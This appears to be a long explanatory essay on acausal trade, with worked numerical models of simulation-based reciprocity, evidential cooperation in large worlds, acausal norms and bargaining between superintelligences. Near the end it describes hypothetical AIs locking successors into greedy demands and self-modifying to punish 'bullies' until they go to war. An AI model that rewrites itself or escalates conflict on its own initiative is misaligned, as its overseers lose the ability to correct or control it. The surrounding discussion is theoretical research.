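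The counting is right on average if the simulated civilisations actually exist. But each civilisation has to draw its sample from its own model of who exists, so if most models leave out a kind of civilisation that does exist, a civilisation of that kind might have no simulators.

### When does it pay to reciprocate?

Neither side in the exchange gave any numbers. The following model does, but it is only an illustration and the numbers are arbitrary.

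Each civilisation picks *k* candidates from its model and spends *s* on simulating each one. If a candidate treats others well, the civilisation spends *c* on providing a benefit worth *b* to the real version. Only a share δ of candidates (the hit rate) are real, so if everyone reciprocates, each real civilisation receives δ*k* benefits on average. A share θ of these benefits depends on the recipient's own conduct. The rest would arrive anyway, because they depend on how others of its type behave.

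A civilisation that stops simulating and paying loses θδ*kb* and saves *k*(*c* + *s*). It is therefore better off reciprocating when

θδ*b* > *c* + *s*.

Suppose a payment is worth 100 times what it costs to make (*b* = 100*c*), and a simulation costs as much as a payment (*s* = *c*). If every payment depends on the recipient's own conduct, θ is 1 and the hit rate must be above 2 per cent. If only a tenth of payments do, θ is 0.1 and the hit rate must be above 20 per cent. If θ is below 0.02, even a perfect hit rate isn't enough.

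Trade can collapse even when every civilisation would gain from it. With θ at 0.1 and a hit rate of 10 per cent, a civilisation that reciprocates receives 10*c* for every simulation it runs and spends 2*c*, so it gains 8*c*. A free-rider loses a tenth of the payments but spends nothing, so it gains 9*c*. If every civilisation free-rides for this reason, none of them receives anything.

The sample size *k* cancels out, so a civilisation that simulates ten others has as much reason to reciprocate as one that simulates a million. But with small samples, whether a civilisation is itself simulated depends more on luck. At a hit rate of 2 per cent and ten simulations each, about 82 per cent of real civilisations would have no simulators. With a million simulations each, the average civilisation would have 20,000 simulators.

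If simulations take almost no resources, the condition becomes θδ > *c*/*b*. The payoffs in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* lead to a similar rule for people who help strangers to earn a good reputation. Helping is worthwhile if the chance that others know the helper's reputation is greater than *c*/*b*.

These hit rates are hard to reach with a model that has many excess bits. If a model spreads its weight evenly over too many candidates, N excess bits give a hit rate of 2⁻ᴺ. A hit rate of 2 per cent allows fewer than 6 excess bits, and one of 20 per cent allows little more than 2. Larger gains from trade would allow more. If a payment were worth a million times as much to the recipient as to the payer, simulations used almost no resources and θ were 1, trade could survive almost 20 excess bits.

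### Coarse models hit more often but reward less precisely

A civilisation can make matches more likely by using vaguer descriptions. "A species that likes round things" is much more likely to match someone than a full history of one particular species. But as descriptions become vaguer, the benefits given in trade depend less on what any one civilisation does.

The sceptic in Ebtekar's thread thought this was unavoidable, and that anyone could at best model some sort of averaged distribution, in which you would appear only as part of an "enormously broad reference class". A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* similarly complained that most writing on the subject misleads readers by describing two agents who can model each other specifically.

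Suppose there is one real civilisation for every 10,000 histories that traders consider possible, and the real ones are spread evenly. A trader that simulates single histories has a hit rate of 0.01 per cent. It could instead sort the histories into classes of 1,000 that want the same goods, simulate one member of a class, and make those goods if that member reciprocates. One class in ten contains a real civilisation, so the hit rate rises to 10 per cent. But within such a class, the chance that the trader simulated the real member is only one in a thousand, so θ falls to 0.1 per cent.

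| Histories in each class | Hit rate (δ) | θ if members decide independently | θδ if members decide independently | θδ if 30% decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 30% |

With the figures used above, θδ has to be more than 2 per cent. If the members of a class decide independently, making the classes larger doesn't help. The last column assumes that a civilisation makes the same decision as 30 per cent of its class, because they all use the same method to decide about trade. If the civilisation treats its decision as determining theirs, as an LDT agent would, θ stays near 30 per cent however large the class is, and trade becomes worthwhile at 1,000 histories.

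So a useful model would be vague about a civilisation's history but precise about how it decides on trades. In practice the 30 per cent would probably fall as the classes grew, since a broader class is likely to include more ways of deciding.

Two commenters elsewhere on LessWrong disagreed about whether rough models are enough for trade. One proposed running a single rough simulation of all Tegmark's mathematical universes and using it to decide broadly what sorts of deals to make. The other suspected that trading with arbitrary partners requires perfectly accurate simulations of them.

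Research on human stereotypes is relevant, although people, unlike civilisations trading acausally, can meet those they stereotype. Stewart and Raihani (2023), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, modelled people who decide whether to cooperate with someone based only on that person's group. Such reciprocity was less likely to evolve when groups were large, and stereotypes then tended to be negative. Even when stereotypes were broadly positive, people often underestimated others' willingness to cooperate. When thinking took more effort, people used stereotypes more often, and their stereotypes were coarser.

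Coarse judgements can sometimes help cooperation. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* models people who can pay to learn an individual's reputation or rely on the reputation of the individual's group. Relying on group reputations could increase cooperation if people shared them more widely than individual reputations. But when people could change how much they relied on group reputations, the results were often worse. Civilisations in different universes can't share either kind of reputation, though they might independently sort each other into the same groups.

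### What should a simulator look for?

Davidson's rule is to help the civilisations that help others. Suppose B simulates C, finds that C is a free-rider, and refuses to help it. If A sees only the refusal, it will refuse to help B. B would then have a reason to help free-riders just to look generous.

People who study reputation call this sort of rule image scoring. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes later work showing that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once people make mistakes, such as failing to help when they meant to. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules that can keep it stable, and found eight. Under all eight, refusing to help someone in good standing damages your reputation, but refusing someone in bad standing needn't. To apply such a rule, A has to know what C did as well as what B did.

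*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) studies a situation much like Davidson's. Strangers meet to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each first sees a small random sample of how the other treated earlier opponents. A few players are committed to fixed habits, such as cooperating most of the time no matter whom they meet. A large multiverse would surely contain some civilisations like that.

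With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, defecting gains a player 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Heller and Mohlin proved that, under mild conditions, cooperation can't survive in any game where defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, however many past actions the players see. Players gain least by defecting against someone whose record of defections suggests they are likely to defect again, so a habitual defector would meet more cooperation than someone with a clean record.

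If the gain from defecting is larger against a defector than against a cooperator, cooperation can survive as long as players see at least two of a partner's past actions. They cooperate if they see no defections, sometimes defect if they see one, and defect if they see two or more.

A simple trade is on the boundary between these cases, because withholding a payment saves an agent *c* whether or not its partner pays. Diminishing returns would push it towards the second case, because an agent is richer once its partner has paid, so saving *c* is worth less to it.

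Heller and Mohlin also asked which information works best, and found that cooperation can survive in every version of the prisoner's dilemma if players see only how their partner treated people who cooperated. Players then don't have to judge whether a refusal to cooperate was justified. Civilisations that run simulations could get this information, because they choose whom a simulated civilisation meets. A could show a simulated B a made-up partner that cooperates and watch what B does, without simulating a real C.

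Davidson suggested a similar approach. If A simulates B, and the simulated B runs simulations of its own, A can put its own universe into them. Davidson thought this would guarantee two-way trade. It would let A see how B would treat A, but the real B still draws its own sample, which probably won't include A, so a generous B will mostly benefit other civilisations. B would still have a reason to behave well, because it can't tell whether the civilisation it is simulating is also simulating B to decide how to treat it.

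Even with a good test, civilisations might never start cooperating. Heller and Mohlin found that universal defection is also stable, however many past actions players see. Davidson's doubt about reaching the better equilibrium is therefore serious, particularly for civilisations with no shared past in which a habit of cooperation could have developed.

### Who pays for the checking?

The players in Heller and Mohlin's game see each other's records for free, but a civilisation must spend *s* on each simulation. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), one player can spend resources on an accurate simulation of the other. This can make up for a lack of trust, but in some games it leaves both players worse off. The information is often worth exactly what the simulator spends to get it. If the other player never cheated, the simulator would learn nothing and have no reason to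 simulate, so the other player could then cheat safely.

Checking saves a civilisation *c* each time it identifies a free-rider. In the illustration, *s* equals *c*, so checking would break even only if every candidate were a free-rider. The civilisation would do better to guess what the candidates want and help them all without checking. But if every civilisation did this, help would no longer depend on conduct, so θ would fall to zero and none of them would have a reason to help.

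*Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* discusses the same problem among people. Those who cooperate but leave the work of assessing others to someone else are free-riders, and they gradually undermine the cooperation that the assessors maintain. The proposed solution adapts an idea from research on punishment, in which people pay into a common fund beforehand, so it is easy to see who hasn't contributed. Civilisations in separate universes can't have a common fund, but they could reward only those that set aside computers for checking, which a simulation might reveal. Each civilisation would then have to check that others were checking, so *s* might rise.

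### Armstrong's rooms and the double decrease

Civilisations also have to decide how much to offer partners that may not exist. In 2017, Armstrong modelled this with agents in separate rooms. The agent in each room exists with some probability and can give up some utility to raise the utility of agents in other rooms. The agents never meet and may not know how many rooms there are. Armstrong assumed that the number of rooms is finite and that a fair deal gives both sides the same gain, and excluded deals made before the agents exist.

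In the simplest case, there are two agents, and each can raise the other's utility by giving up some of its own. An agent gives up almost nothing at first, but once it has raised the other's utility by *x*, it loses utility at a rate of *x* per further unit. If both agents certainly exist, each raises the other's utility by 1 unit and loses 1/2 a unit doing so, so each gains 1/2 a unit overall.

Now suppose each thinks the other exists with probability *q*. If both give *y*, each expects to gain *qy* − *y*²/2, which is largest when *y* equals *q*. The expected gain is then *q*²/2.

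| Probability that the other exists | Each gives | Cost of giving | Expected return | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

In this model, halving the probability that a partner exists cuts an agent's expected gain to a quarter, because the agent is half as likely to have a partner and a partner that does exist gives half as much. Armstrong called this the "double decrease".

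Other doubts, such as what partners want or whether they will defect, would have a similar effect. Armstrong suggested a way for particular agents to opt out of acausal trade. He later wondered whether the suggestion itself amounted to a tariff on the whole network, since traders would now expect fewer partners and offer less. But one reader expected trade to become easier in the medium term, because agents would better understand what others might do.

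The same effect favours popular goals. A goal that many agents share attracts more traders, and each of them gives more because it expects more in return.

### Unusual agents

Agents in other rooms know nothing about you in particular. They may be able to estimate how often life evolves and what it tends to want, but if you are unusual, you can't let them know that you exist. An unusual agent might take its own existence as evidence that its kind is more common than it would otherwise have thought. Only others of its kind can reason from the same evidence, so it probably won't trade much with anyone else. Trade can also fail when only one side is unusual. If A expects agents like B to be common, but agents like B expect agents like A to be rare, A will find it hard to get a deal.

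Being unusual also makes it safe to defect. Armstrong imagined that humans all want the same thing and choose one person to decide what humanity does. By coincidence, they choose someone whose way of making decisions is unrelated to everyone else's. Agents elsewhere can't know this, so they treat humanity as they would have anyway. The chosen person can therefore stop doing what those agents want without losing anything they provide. The case for defecting is even stronger if this person also wants different things from everyone else, because those agents are providing what ordinary humans want.

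In the earlier model, δ and θ are both low for an unusual agent, because few simulators sample it and hardly any of the payments it does receive depend on its own conduct. Armstrong added that a community can't plan to exploit this loophole by choosing an unusual person, because that choice would then no longer be unlikely and others could predict it. An unusual agent might have some reason to behave if it could be in a simulation, but simulators learn little from such agents and so have little reason to run them.

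Armstrong concluded that most difficulties with acausal trade are practical rather than theoretical. If every agent were unusual enough and had different enough goals, there might be no trade at all.

### Could sheer numbers make up for this?

Armstrong nevertheless thought that the number of possible agents could be so enormous that a lot of trade would happen anyway. The number would probably have to be that large to make up for the guesswork involved in trading with agents who, as far as we can tell, are imaginary.

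In the rooms model, an agent that deals separately with *n* others, each of which exists with probability *q*, expects to gain *nq*²/2. A million possible partners that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing are worth as much as one that certainly exists. The agent loses 0.5 in total by giving each of them 0.001, and gains about 1 because about a thousand of them exist and give it 0.001 each. If the probability were one in a million, it would need a trillion possible partners for the same expected gain.

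But this works only because the first tiny gift to each partner barely reduces the agent's payoff, and the model leaves out the effort of finding out what a partner wants. Suppose examining each candidate reduces the agent's payoff by 0.001. A deal then makes up for that loss only if the partner's chance of existing is above about 4.5 per cent. With a million candidates, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing, the agent would lose 1,000 on the search to gain 0.5 from trade. Large numbers can make trade with doubtful partners worthwhile only if examining each one takes extremely little effort, or if one examination covers a great many of them.

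Having many partners also doesn't average out a doubt that applies to all of them at once. If Tegmark's mathematical universes don't exist, neither do any of the partners in them. Armstrong pointed out that an agent that wants as many spheres as possible doesn't mind this, because a one-in-a-million chance of a million partners is worth as much to it as one certain partner. The same gamble is worth only a thousandth as much as a certain partner to an agent whose satisfaction is the square root of the number of spheres it gets. The partners who are easiest to please with small amounts would therefore gain the least from an enormous but doubtful multiverse.

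## Can civilisations cooperate without finding anyone in particular?

In one proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), a civilisation estimates what distant agents want as a group and helps to provide it, treating its own decision as evidence about theirs. It doesn't examine any individual partner, so it avoids the effort of investigating doubtful ones.

### Twenty letters

Oesterheld set out the idea in 2017, starting from another of Hofstadter's games. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't communicate. Each can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or take $5. They get $38 each if they all give and $5 each if they all take. Taking leaves a player $5 better off whatever the others do. But the organiser also tells them in the letter that he or she picked them because they think alike about such problems.

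Suppose you are one of the twenty, and each of the others is more likely to give if you give than if you take. Giving is worthwhile if the difference between those two probabilities is more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points, so the players don't have to be near-copies of one another.

Applied to a multiverse, the argument has four steps.

1. There are probably many agents elsewhere who think about this problem in much the same way as we do.
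2. Some of them have different values from ours, and care about what happens in our part of the multiverse.
3. If we decide to serve their values whenever that takes little from our own, our decision is evidence that they will do the same for us.
4. We should therefore choose as if we were choosing for all of them.

Oesterheld's example is someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world with little suffering left. Further effort on that goal would gain them 1 unit of value, but the same effort could create a happy society full of art and science, worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value such things. In another universe, an art lover has plenty of art but is surrounded by suffering that she could easily relieve. If the same numbers apply to her, each gets 1 unit if both work on their own goals and 100 if both work on the other's. Neither has to know that the other exists,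 only that someone in such a position probably does.

We might also help agents who can do nothing for us in return, because doing so is evidence that agents whom we can't help are helping us.

### One sum for everyone

Oesterheld argues that all the cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities:

U = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Here *u*ᵢ measures how well things go by the values of cooperator *i*, and λᵢ is the weight those values get. With equal weights, the suffering reducer can add 100 to the sum by creating the happy society and only 1 by reducing suffering further, so they create the society. If another such society would add only 0.5, they should go back to reducing suffering.

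Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proved that cooperators generally waste something if they use different weights. Suppose A counts a unit of suffering relief as worth three units of art, while B counts them equally. A will shift resources towards relief until one more unit of relief would mean three fewer units of art, and B will stop when it would mean one fewer. If A then produces one less unit of relief and three more of art, while B produces two more units of relief and two fewer of art, the total of each rises by one unit.

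The proof doesn't determine the weights. Oesterheld suggested scaling each utility function by how much it varies across the available options, so that no one's values dominate. Treutlein gives an example in which this method makes one player give up 1 unit, for nothing in return, so that another can gain 3. The first player would do better by not cooperating, so the cooperators still have to bargain over the weights.

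### When does cooperating pay?

In Treutlein's model, *n* players live in separate universes. Each has a type, which consists of its values and circumstances. A player knows its own type but has only probabilities for everyone else's. The expected utility of a player of type *t* is

EU(*t*) = *u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × *u*(*t*′, *t*).

The first term is what the player does for its own values. In the second, *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability the player assigns to another player being of type *t*′, and *u*(*t*′, *t*) is what a player of that type does for it. When *n* is large, the second term is far bigger than the first, so a player's own action matters to it mainly as evidence about what the others do.

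Suppose there are two equally common types of player, and all players make the same choice. A player that cooperates produces 2 units for each type's values, and one that defects produces 3 units for its own type's values and nothing for the other's. With one other player, each player gets an expected 4 units for its own values if both cooperate and 4.5 if both defect. With ten others, it gets 22 if everyone cooperates and 18 if everyone defects. Cooperating means a player produces one unit less for its own values but gets an expected half a unit more from each other player, so cooperation is better once there are more than two others.

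Treutlein describes such cases using the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a *dependency equilibrium*. The players share a belief about how their choices are correlated, and each does what is best given what its own choice indicates about the others'. Treutlein proved that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if every type does at least as well in it as when all of them serve themselves. The theorem shows that the beliefs behind cooperation are consistent, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to hold them. If the players' choices are independent, the only equilibrium is for all of them to serve themselves.

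Treutlein also allows for players who don't reason in the same way. For two types and a very large population, the condition for cooperating comes down to

(1 − *p*) × *r*₂ × *G* > *p* × *r*₁ × *L*.

Here *p* is the share of agents who have the player's values. A share *r*₁ of those agents decide as the player does, as do a share *r*₂ of the agents with the other values. The player gains *G* when an agent with the other values cooperates and loses *L* when an agent with its own values cooperates.

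If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are equal, they cancel, so it makes no difference whether everyone reasons alike or only one agent in a hundred does. In the example of suffering and art, *G* is 100 and *L* is 1, so cooperating would then be worthwhile unless more than 99 per cent of agents shared the player's values. But *r*₂ might be much smaller than *r*₁. With equal numbers of suffering reducers and art lovers, cooperating is not worthwhile if *r*₂ is less than a hundredth of *r*₁. ECL can therefore work when correlations are weak, but not when agents are correlated almost entirely with others who want the same things.

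Even with perfect correlation, agents gain less the more they expect others to share their values. The next table applies Treutlein's formulas to two types of agent, each of which can spend resources on either type's values. It shows gains relative to what a player could expect if everyone served only their own values.

| Chance that another agent has the other values | Gain if satisfaction is the square root of resources | Gain if it is the logarithm, with a billion units each |
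|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.7% |

The middle column shows Armstrong's double decrease again. Under logarithmic satisfaction, the gains fall much more slowly, because the first few resources spent on anyone's values are worth so much.

These results assume that all players start from the same prior over types, and Treutlein warns that the analysis might not hold without that assumption. It also might not hold if there are about as many types as players. Each type would then have only a few agents, however large the multiverse was, and the situation could be more like the two-player game, in which players didn't benefit from cooperating.

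### The postal worker

Oesterheld uses a version of the letter game to illustrate the idea that "lack of knowledge is evidential power". A postal worker looks at your card and tells you that, according to a very reliable prediction, 18 of the other 19 players will take the money. Your choice then gives you almost no evidence about theirs, so you have no reason to give. The same would be true if the prediction were that all 19 would give. Every player hears a prediction like this, so nearly all of them take the money and end up poorer than if the postal worker had said nothing.

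Humans have plenty of this power because we know almost nothing about other civilisations. A superintelligence with galaxies of computers might not. Each time it accurately simulates another civilisation, it learns what that civilisation does, as it would from the postal worker, and its own choice then provides less evidence. The computing that was supposed to make trade possible could therefore undermine ECL.

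Oesterheld's answer is to be updateless. If the players commit to giving before they hear any predictions, hearing them won't change that decision. A civilisation could likewise settle its policy towards distant agents before it begins to simulate them. At that point it would know very little about what they wanted, but its policy could be to help with whatever it later found the cooperators valued.

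ECL still requires some modelling of other minds. To estimate what your choice indicates about someone similar but not identical to you, you have to work out what they would conclude in a slightly different situation, while they do the same with you. Treutlein sees no principled distinction between this and acausal trade. In practice, though, an agent using ECL can make do with a much cruder model, which is why Treutlein thinks humans might manage ECL but acausal trade is probably only for superhuman AI.

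### Whose values go into the sum?

A civilisation also needs to know which values to include. It should count only agents whose decisions are correlated with its own, because only they can give it evidence of help in return. These agents must also care about the civilisation's universe and want something it can provide. Oesterheld thinks biological and cultural evolution can provide at least weak evidence about their values.

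This is far less than a trader needs to know about a particular partner, since errors about anybody's history don't matter, though errors about values still do. If a civilisation divides its help equally among 1,000 sets of values, and only 10 of them belong to real cooperators, it wastes 99 per cent of what it gives. If the other civilisations are just as inaccurate, cooperating is worthwhile only if help is worth more than about 100 times what it takes to provide. The suffering reducer and the art lover would gain roughly as much as they gave up.

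Buhler objects that the agents we are correlated with may mostly want what we already want, and this objection is harder to avoid. Forethought expresses the gains from ECL as a ratio: the number of correlated agents who share our widely held values, divided by the number who also share our private ones. If a trillion correlated agents want flourishing societies and a million of those also share our private projects, the ratio is a million. We should then switch to building flourishing societies if we value them more than a millionth as much as our projects. If nearly all the correlated agents share our private projects too, the ratio is close to one and we gain almost nothing.

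Researchers at Forethought disagree about how closely decision procedures and private values are correlated, and therefore about how large the ratio is. Their figure of more than 10³⁰ is an example, not a joint estimate. They agree that ECL removes the temptation to free-ride, because an agent that keeps its resources for itself should expect the agents correlated with it to do the same.

Superintelligences may be more correlated with one another than humans are. In one version of Hofstadter's game, players learn from the letter that they are all highly rational, but it doesn't mention similarity. If there is one rational answer and everyone finds it, they will all choose alike whatever their goals are. Mature superintelligences might likewise all arrive at the best decision theory, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ would then be close together even for paperclip makers and art lovers. Oesterheld prefers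 to argue from similarity, because civilisations have no such assurance that the others are rational. Agents that agree on decision theory could still act differently because they have seen different evidence.

People who could gain from ECL might not respond to it, either. Forethought points out that people today often spend a fixed share of their money on good causes, however much good each dollar does. A civilisation with preferences like that would give no more to widely shared goals after learning that its gift was evidence that a trillion other civilisations would give too.

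### Deals made before existence

Updatelessness solves the problem of the postal worker, but it is not obvious how much knowledge an agent should set aside. It could set aside even the knowledge of its own values. It would then act as if all possible agents had made a deal before any of them existed, with each set of values *v* weighted by its prior probability:

U = Σ *P*(*v*) × *u*ᵥ

This resembles ECL's weighted sum, but includes values that nobody has. An agent following it would need only the prior and wouldn't have to find out who exists. However, the weights would again depend on the choice of reference machine.

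In another post from his 2017 series *Acausal Trade*, Armstrong argues that no agent has a reason to accept such a deal. He compares the deal to a bet on a coin toss. On tails, a perfect predictor asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth $4,950 on average, so even an ordinary profit-seeker would do it. If you first hear about the bet after the coin has landed tails, paying only loses you $100.

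An agent cannot insure itself against what was settled before it existed. Suppose someone tells you that you had an even chance of being born with completely different values, which you find stupid. You might have liked insurance against that, but you never existed at a time when you could still have profited from it. In Armstrong's words, "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late." An agent that ignores the universal deal will therefore never find a selfish reason to change its mind, whereas a causal decision theory (CDT) agent that expects to meet predictors has a reason to change its decision theory.

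Armstrong allows some exceptions. Agreeing could still benefit you if you might be a simulation that someone is running to decide which agents to create. A large network of agents might also enforce the deal. And if the worlds in which you never existed are real and you care about them, you have ordinary reasons to trade with their inhabitants.

The last exception could be very broad. In Tegmark's multiverse of mathematical structures, nearly every possible agent exists somewhere, so a universal deal would have parties that actually exist. It would still differ from the deal Armstrong rejects, because each agent would join knowing its own values and would leave if it expected to lose. Agents that could offer little would therefore probably get less weight than the prior gives them.

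### An economy instead of partners

Critch proposes that civilisations make what all the traders together would value, which is another way to avoid dealing with partners individually. Only paperclip lovers will reward a civilisation for making paperclips, but many traders may reward it at once for making something that most of them value. Critch calls the whole network of traders an "acausal economy".

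He expects this economy to have rules as well as demands, since civilisations could refuse trades they found objectionable. His best guess is that the most widely shared rules require consent before anyone crosses a boundary, such as a cell membrane, skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. Under such a rule, a civilisation would need consent before filling another's region of the cosmos with copies of itself.

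Dai asked why civilisations would settle on norms like these when each could work out its values exactly and merge them with everyone else's into one utility function. Critch replied that merging is risky, because a partner may have exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share of the result. Civilisations would need norms about when and how to merge before they could do it safely.

Dai also suspected that much of the economy would consist of misaligned AIs that civilisations like ours had created by accident. That would make total demand much harder to estimate, since the goals of such AIs might have little in common. Another reader wondered why the economy would protect humans at all, since we have so little to contribute. A superintelligence would have more to offer, but the same question would arise for any weaker civilisation.

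### Norms that strangers could guess

In 2026 Critch tried to show how civilisations could arrive at the same norms separately. In the thought experiment, a vast and varied population of intelligent beings considers whether a kind of act is good or bad, and each being tries to give the answer that most of the others will give. The act is *Schelling-good* if the most common answer is "good".

Critch compares this with a version of Schelling's meeting problem set in Paris, where the Eiffel Tower is an obvious guess. If ten strangers also have to join the meeting, most people become more confident in the Eiffel Tower, because individual quirks matter less in a larger group. This makes everyone more willing to go there, which raises confidence further. A population drawn from the whole cosmos would be larger still, but its members would have far less in common than visitors to Paris.

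The superintelligences would at least all come from civilisations that had survived. A civilisation needs its parts to have reliable supplies, and it works badly if every part has to guard against all the others. That is a short argument that stealing is bad, while the arguments that it is good are long and contrived. Anyone trying to guess the common answer would notice this difference and expect others to notice it too. Critch argues in the same way that mutually beneficial trade is Schelling-good.

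Critch distinguishes recognising a norm from obeying it. In some communities where he grew up, anyone would have known that the expected answer about premarital sex was "bad", but most people were having it anyway. This limits the argument's support for trade, since a civilisation might recognise that trade is good without making anything for anybody. The norm also doesn't specify what to make, and a rule against stealing has little use between universes that can't reach each other.

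Dai doubted that the beings would ask the same questions. People who write software with AI agents constantly shut them down and take back their resources, and don't regard it as killing or stealing. A civilisation of countless agents aligned to one central superintelligence might do the same and never think of theft as a moral issue. That is close to the kind of civilisation in the original claim. Critch answered that the thought experiment assumes everyone is considering the same question. He also said that he had been looking for a word for taking something across a boundary, and hadn't started from human morality. But real civilisations in separate universes would have to choose the question for themselves, and Critch's argument doesn't show that they would choose the same one.

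The obvious answer also depends on who is guessing. A Parisian who read about the meeting first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame.

In a separate discussion, one person doubted that acausal trade has any useful, fully general high-level abstractions. Another thought it might, but admitted that some of the stronger arguments rely on the physics of our universe. Critch's boundaries, for example, separate regions that affect each other only weakly, and a universe with very different laws might not have any such boundaries. Norms about boundaries are therefore a better guide to civilisations in distant space or other quantum branches than to those in most of Tegmark's mathematical universes.

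### A different kind of deal

ECL is the strongest reply to the sceptic's objection that "finding" a partner involves hidden assumptions, because it doesn't require a civilisation to find anyone. The sceptic also said that a trader would have to average over everyone who might respond. ECL starts from that average, and a rough estimate of it may be enough. If ECL counts as trade, the literal claim that superintelligences would find some way to trade looks more plausible.

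But the reasons for believing it are no longer the ones the commenter gave. Galaxies of computronium would help little, since the main uncertainties are about decision theory and how similarly different kinds of minds reason. More computing power might help estimate what evolved species want, but it could also weaken the correlations that ECL depends on. A superintelligence that followed CDT would have no reason to take part, however much it could compute. Oesterheld shows that a CDT agent might commit in advance to cooperating with future copies of itself, but this commitment wouldn't extend to strangers who already exist elsewhere.

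The rewards differ too. ECL would give a civilisation more of what many agents value, such as happy beings or an end to suffering. The commenter also wanted our own civilisation to outlast its universe. The survival of one particular civilisation would get almost no weight in a sum over all the cooperators' values, and nobody trying to increase that sum would have a reason to work out who we were.

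## Could a found partner still be lost to bargaining or threats?

A civilisation that wants something only a particular partner can supply, such as more time after its universe ends, has to strike a deal with that partner. Even if it has found the partner, knows what the partner wants and can predict its choices well, the two still have to settle on terms without exchanging offers. The theorems about programs that read each other's code don't determine those terms, because they allow almost any division of the gains.

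### Two reasonable rules

Suppose a trade between A and B would produce a surplus worth 100 galaxies. They can divide it in any way by adjusting how much each makes for the other. B's satisfaction is proportional to its share. A's satisfaction is the square root of its share, so A has diminishing returns. Without a deal, neither gets any of the surplus.

In 1950 John Nash proposed that bargainers choose the outcome with the largest product of their gains. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed that each bargainer get the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose A gains √*s* from a share *s*, and B gains 1 − *s* from the rest. Nash's rule maximises √*s* × (1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 1/3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires √*s* = 1 − *s*, which gives an *s* of about 0.382.

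| Rule | A's galaxies | B's galaxies | A's satisfaction | B's satisfaction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0.577 | 0.667 | 0.385 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38.2 | 61.8 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.354 |

Both rules have good arguments behind them. Nash's rule gives the same result if an option that nobody would have chosen is ruled out. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, improving the options for a bargainer never leaves it worse off. No rule can have both of these properties as well as the other virtues that the two rules share, so two careful civilisations could easily prefer different rules.

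If A follows Kalai and Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, they expect 38.2 and 66.7 galaxies, which is 4.9 more than the 100 available. If each refuses to accept less, there is no deal and they lose all 100. With the rules swapped, they would have asked for only 95.1 in total, and the deal could have gone ahead.

Accurate prediction may not settle how A and B divide the galaxies. B could simulate A, see that it will insist on 38.2 galaxies, and accept the rest. But if A can foresee that B will give way, it has no reason to stop at 38.2.

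### Committing before looking

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) describes how this can turn into a race. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and whoever swerves loses. A driver who throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash.

Agents in different universes have no common clock to determine who moves first. Kokotajlo instead defines the order by what each agent knows when it chooses. An agent that learns of its partner's commitment and then adapts to it has moved second, regardless of the date in its own universe.

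*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a surplus. Suppose that agents who look before deciding split the surplus equally with each other and give way to anyone who has already committed.

| | B looks first | B commits to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **A looks first** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
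| **A commits to 60%** | A gets 60, B gets 40 | Both get 0 |

If B looks first with probability *p*, A does better by committing when 60*p* is greater than 50*p* + 40(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 80 per cent. If the commitment is to demand 90 per cent instead, and agents who look still accept the remaining 10, *p* only has to be above 20 per cent. Committing to a greedy demand is more tempting when others give way more readily, but if both agents do it, they get nothing.

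So searching for partners carries a strategic risk as well as using computing power. If civilisation A devotes a galaxy to working out exactly what B will demand, A becomes the agent that looks first. If B predicts this, it can demand more than it would from an agent that hadn't looked. Extra computers help A learn B's demand sooner but don't reduce it.

In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto compared the problem to Go. More computing power makes it easier to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of yourself. More intelligent bargainers can find better ways to coordinate, but also cleverer ways to get a bit more for themselves. Soto knew of no convincing argument that the better coordination would outweigh the cleverer attempts to gain an advantage.

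Avoiding information about a partner may not protect a trader from this kind of influence. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can resist it by not simulating its partner until it has committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now defends only the weaker claim that the proposed solution can stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. A trader also can't avoid learning about its partner altogether. It might study B's tastes and leave B's bargaining policy until later, but it can guess a good deal about that policy from game theory alone.

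Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think about game theory for a little while and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Many years later they meet and go to war. With the numbers above, they would be fighting over about five galaxies. Agents in separate universes can't fight, but one can refuse to trade or can make things that the other hates.

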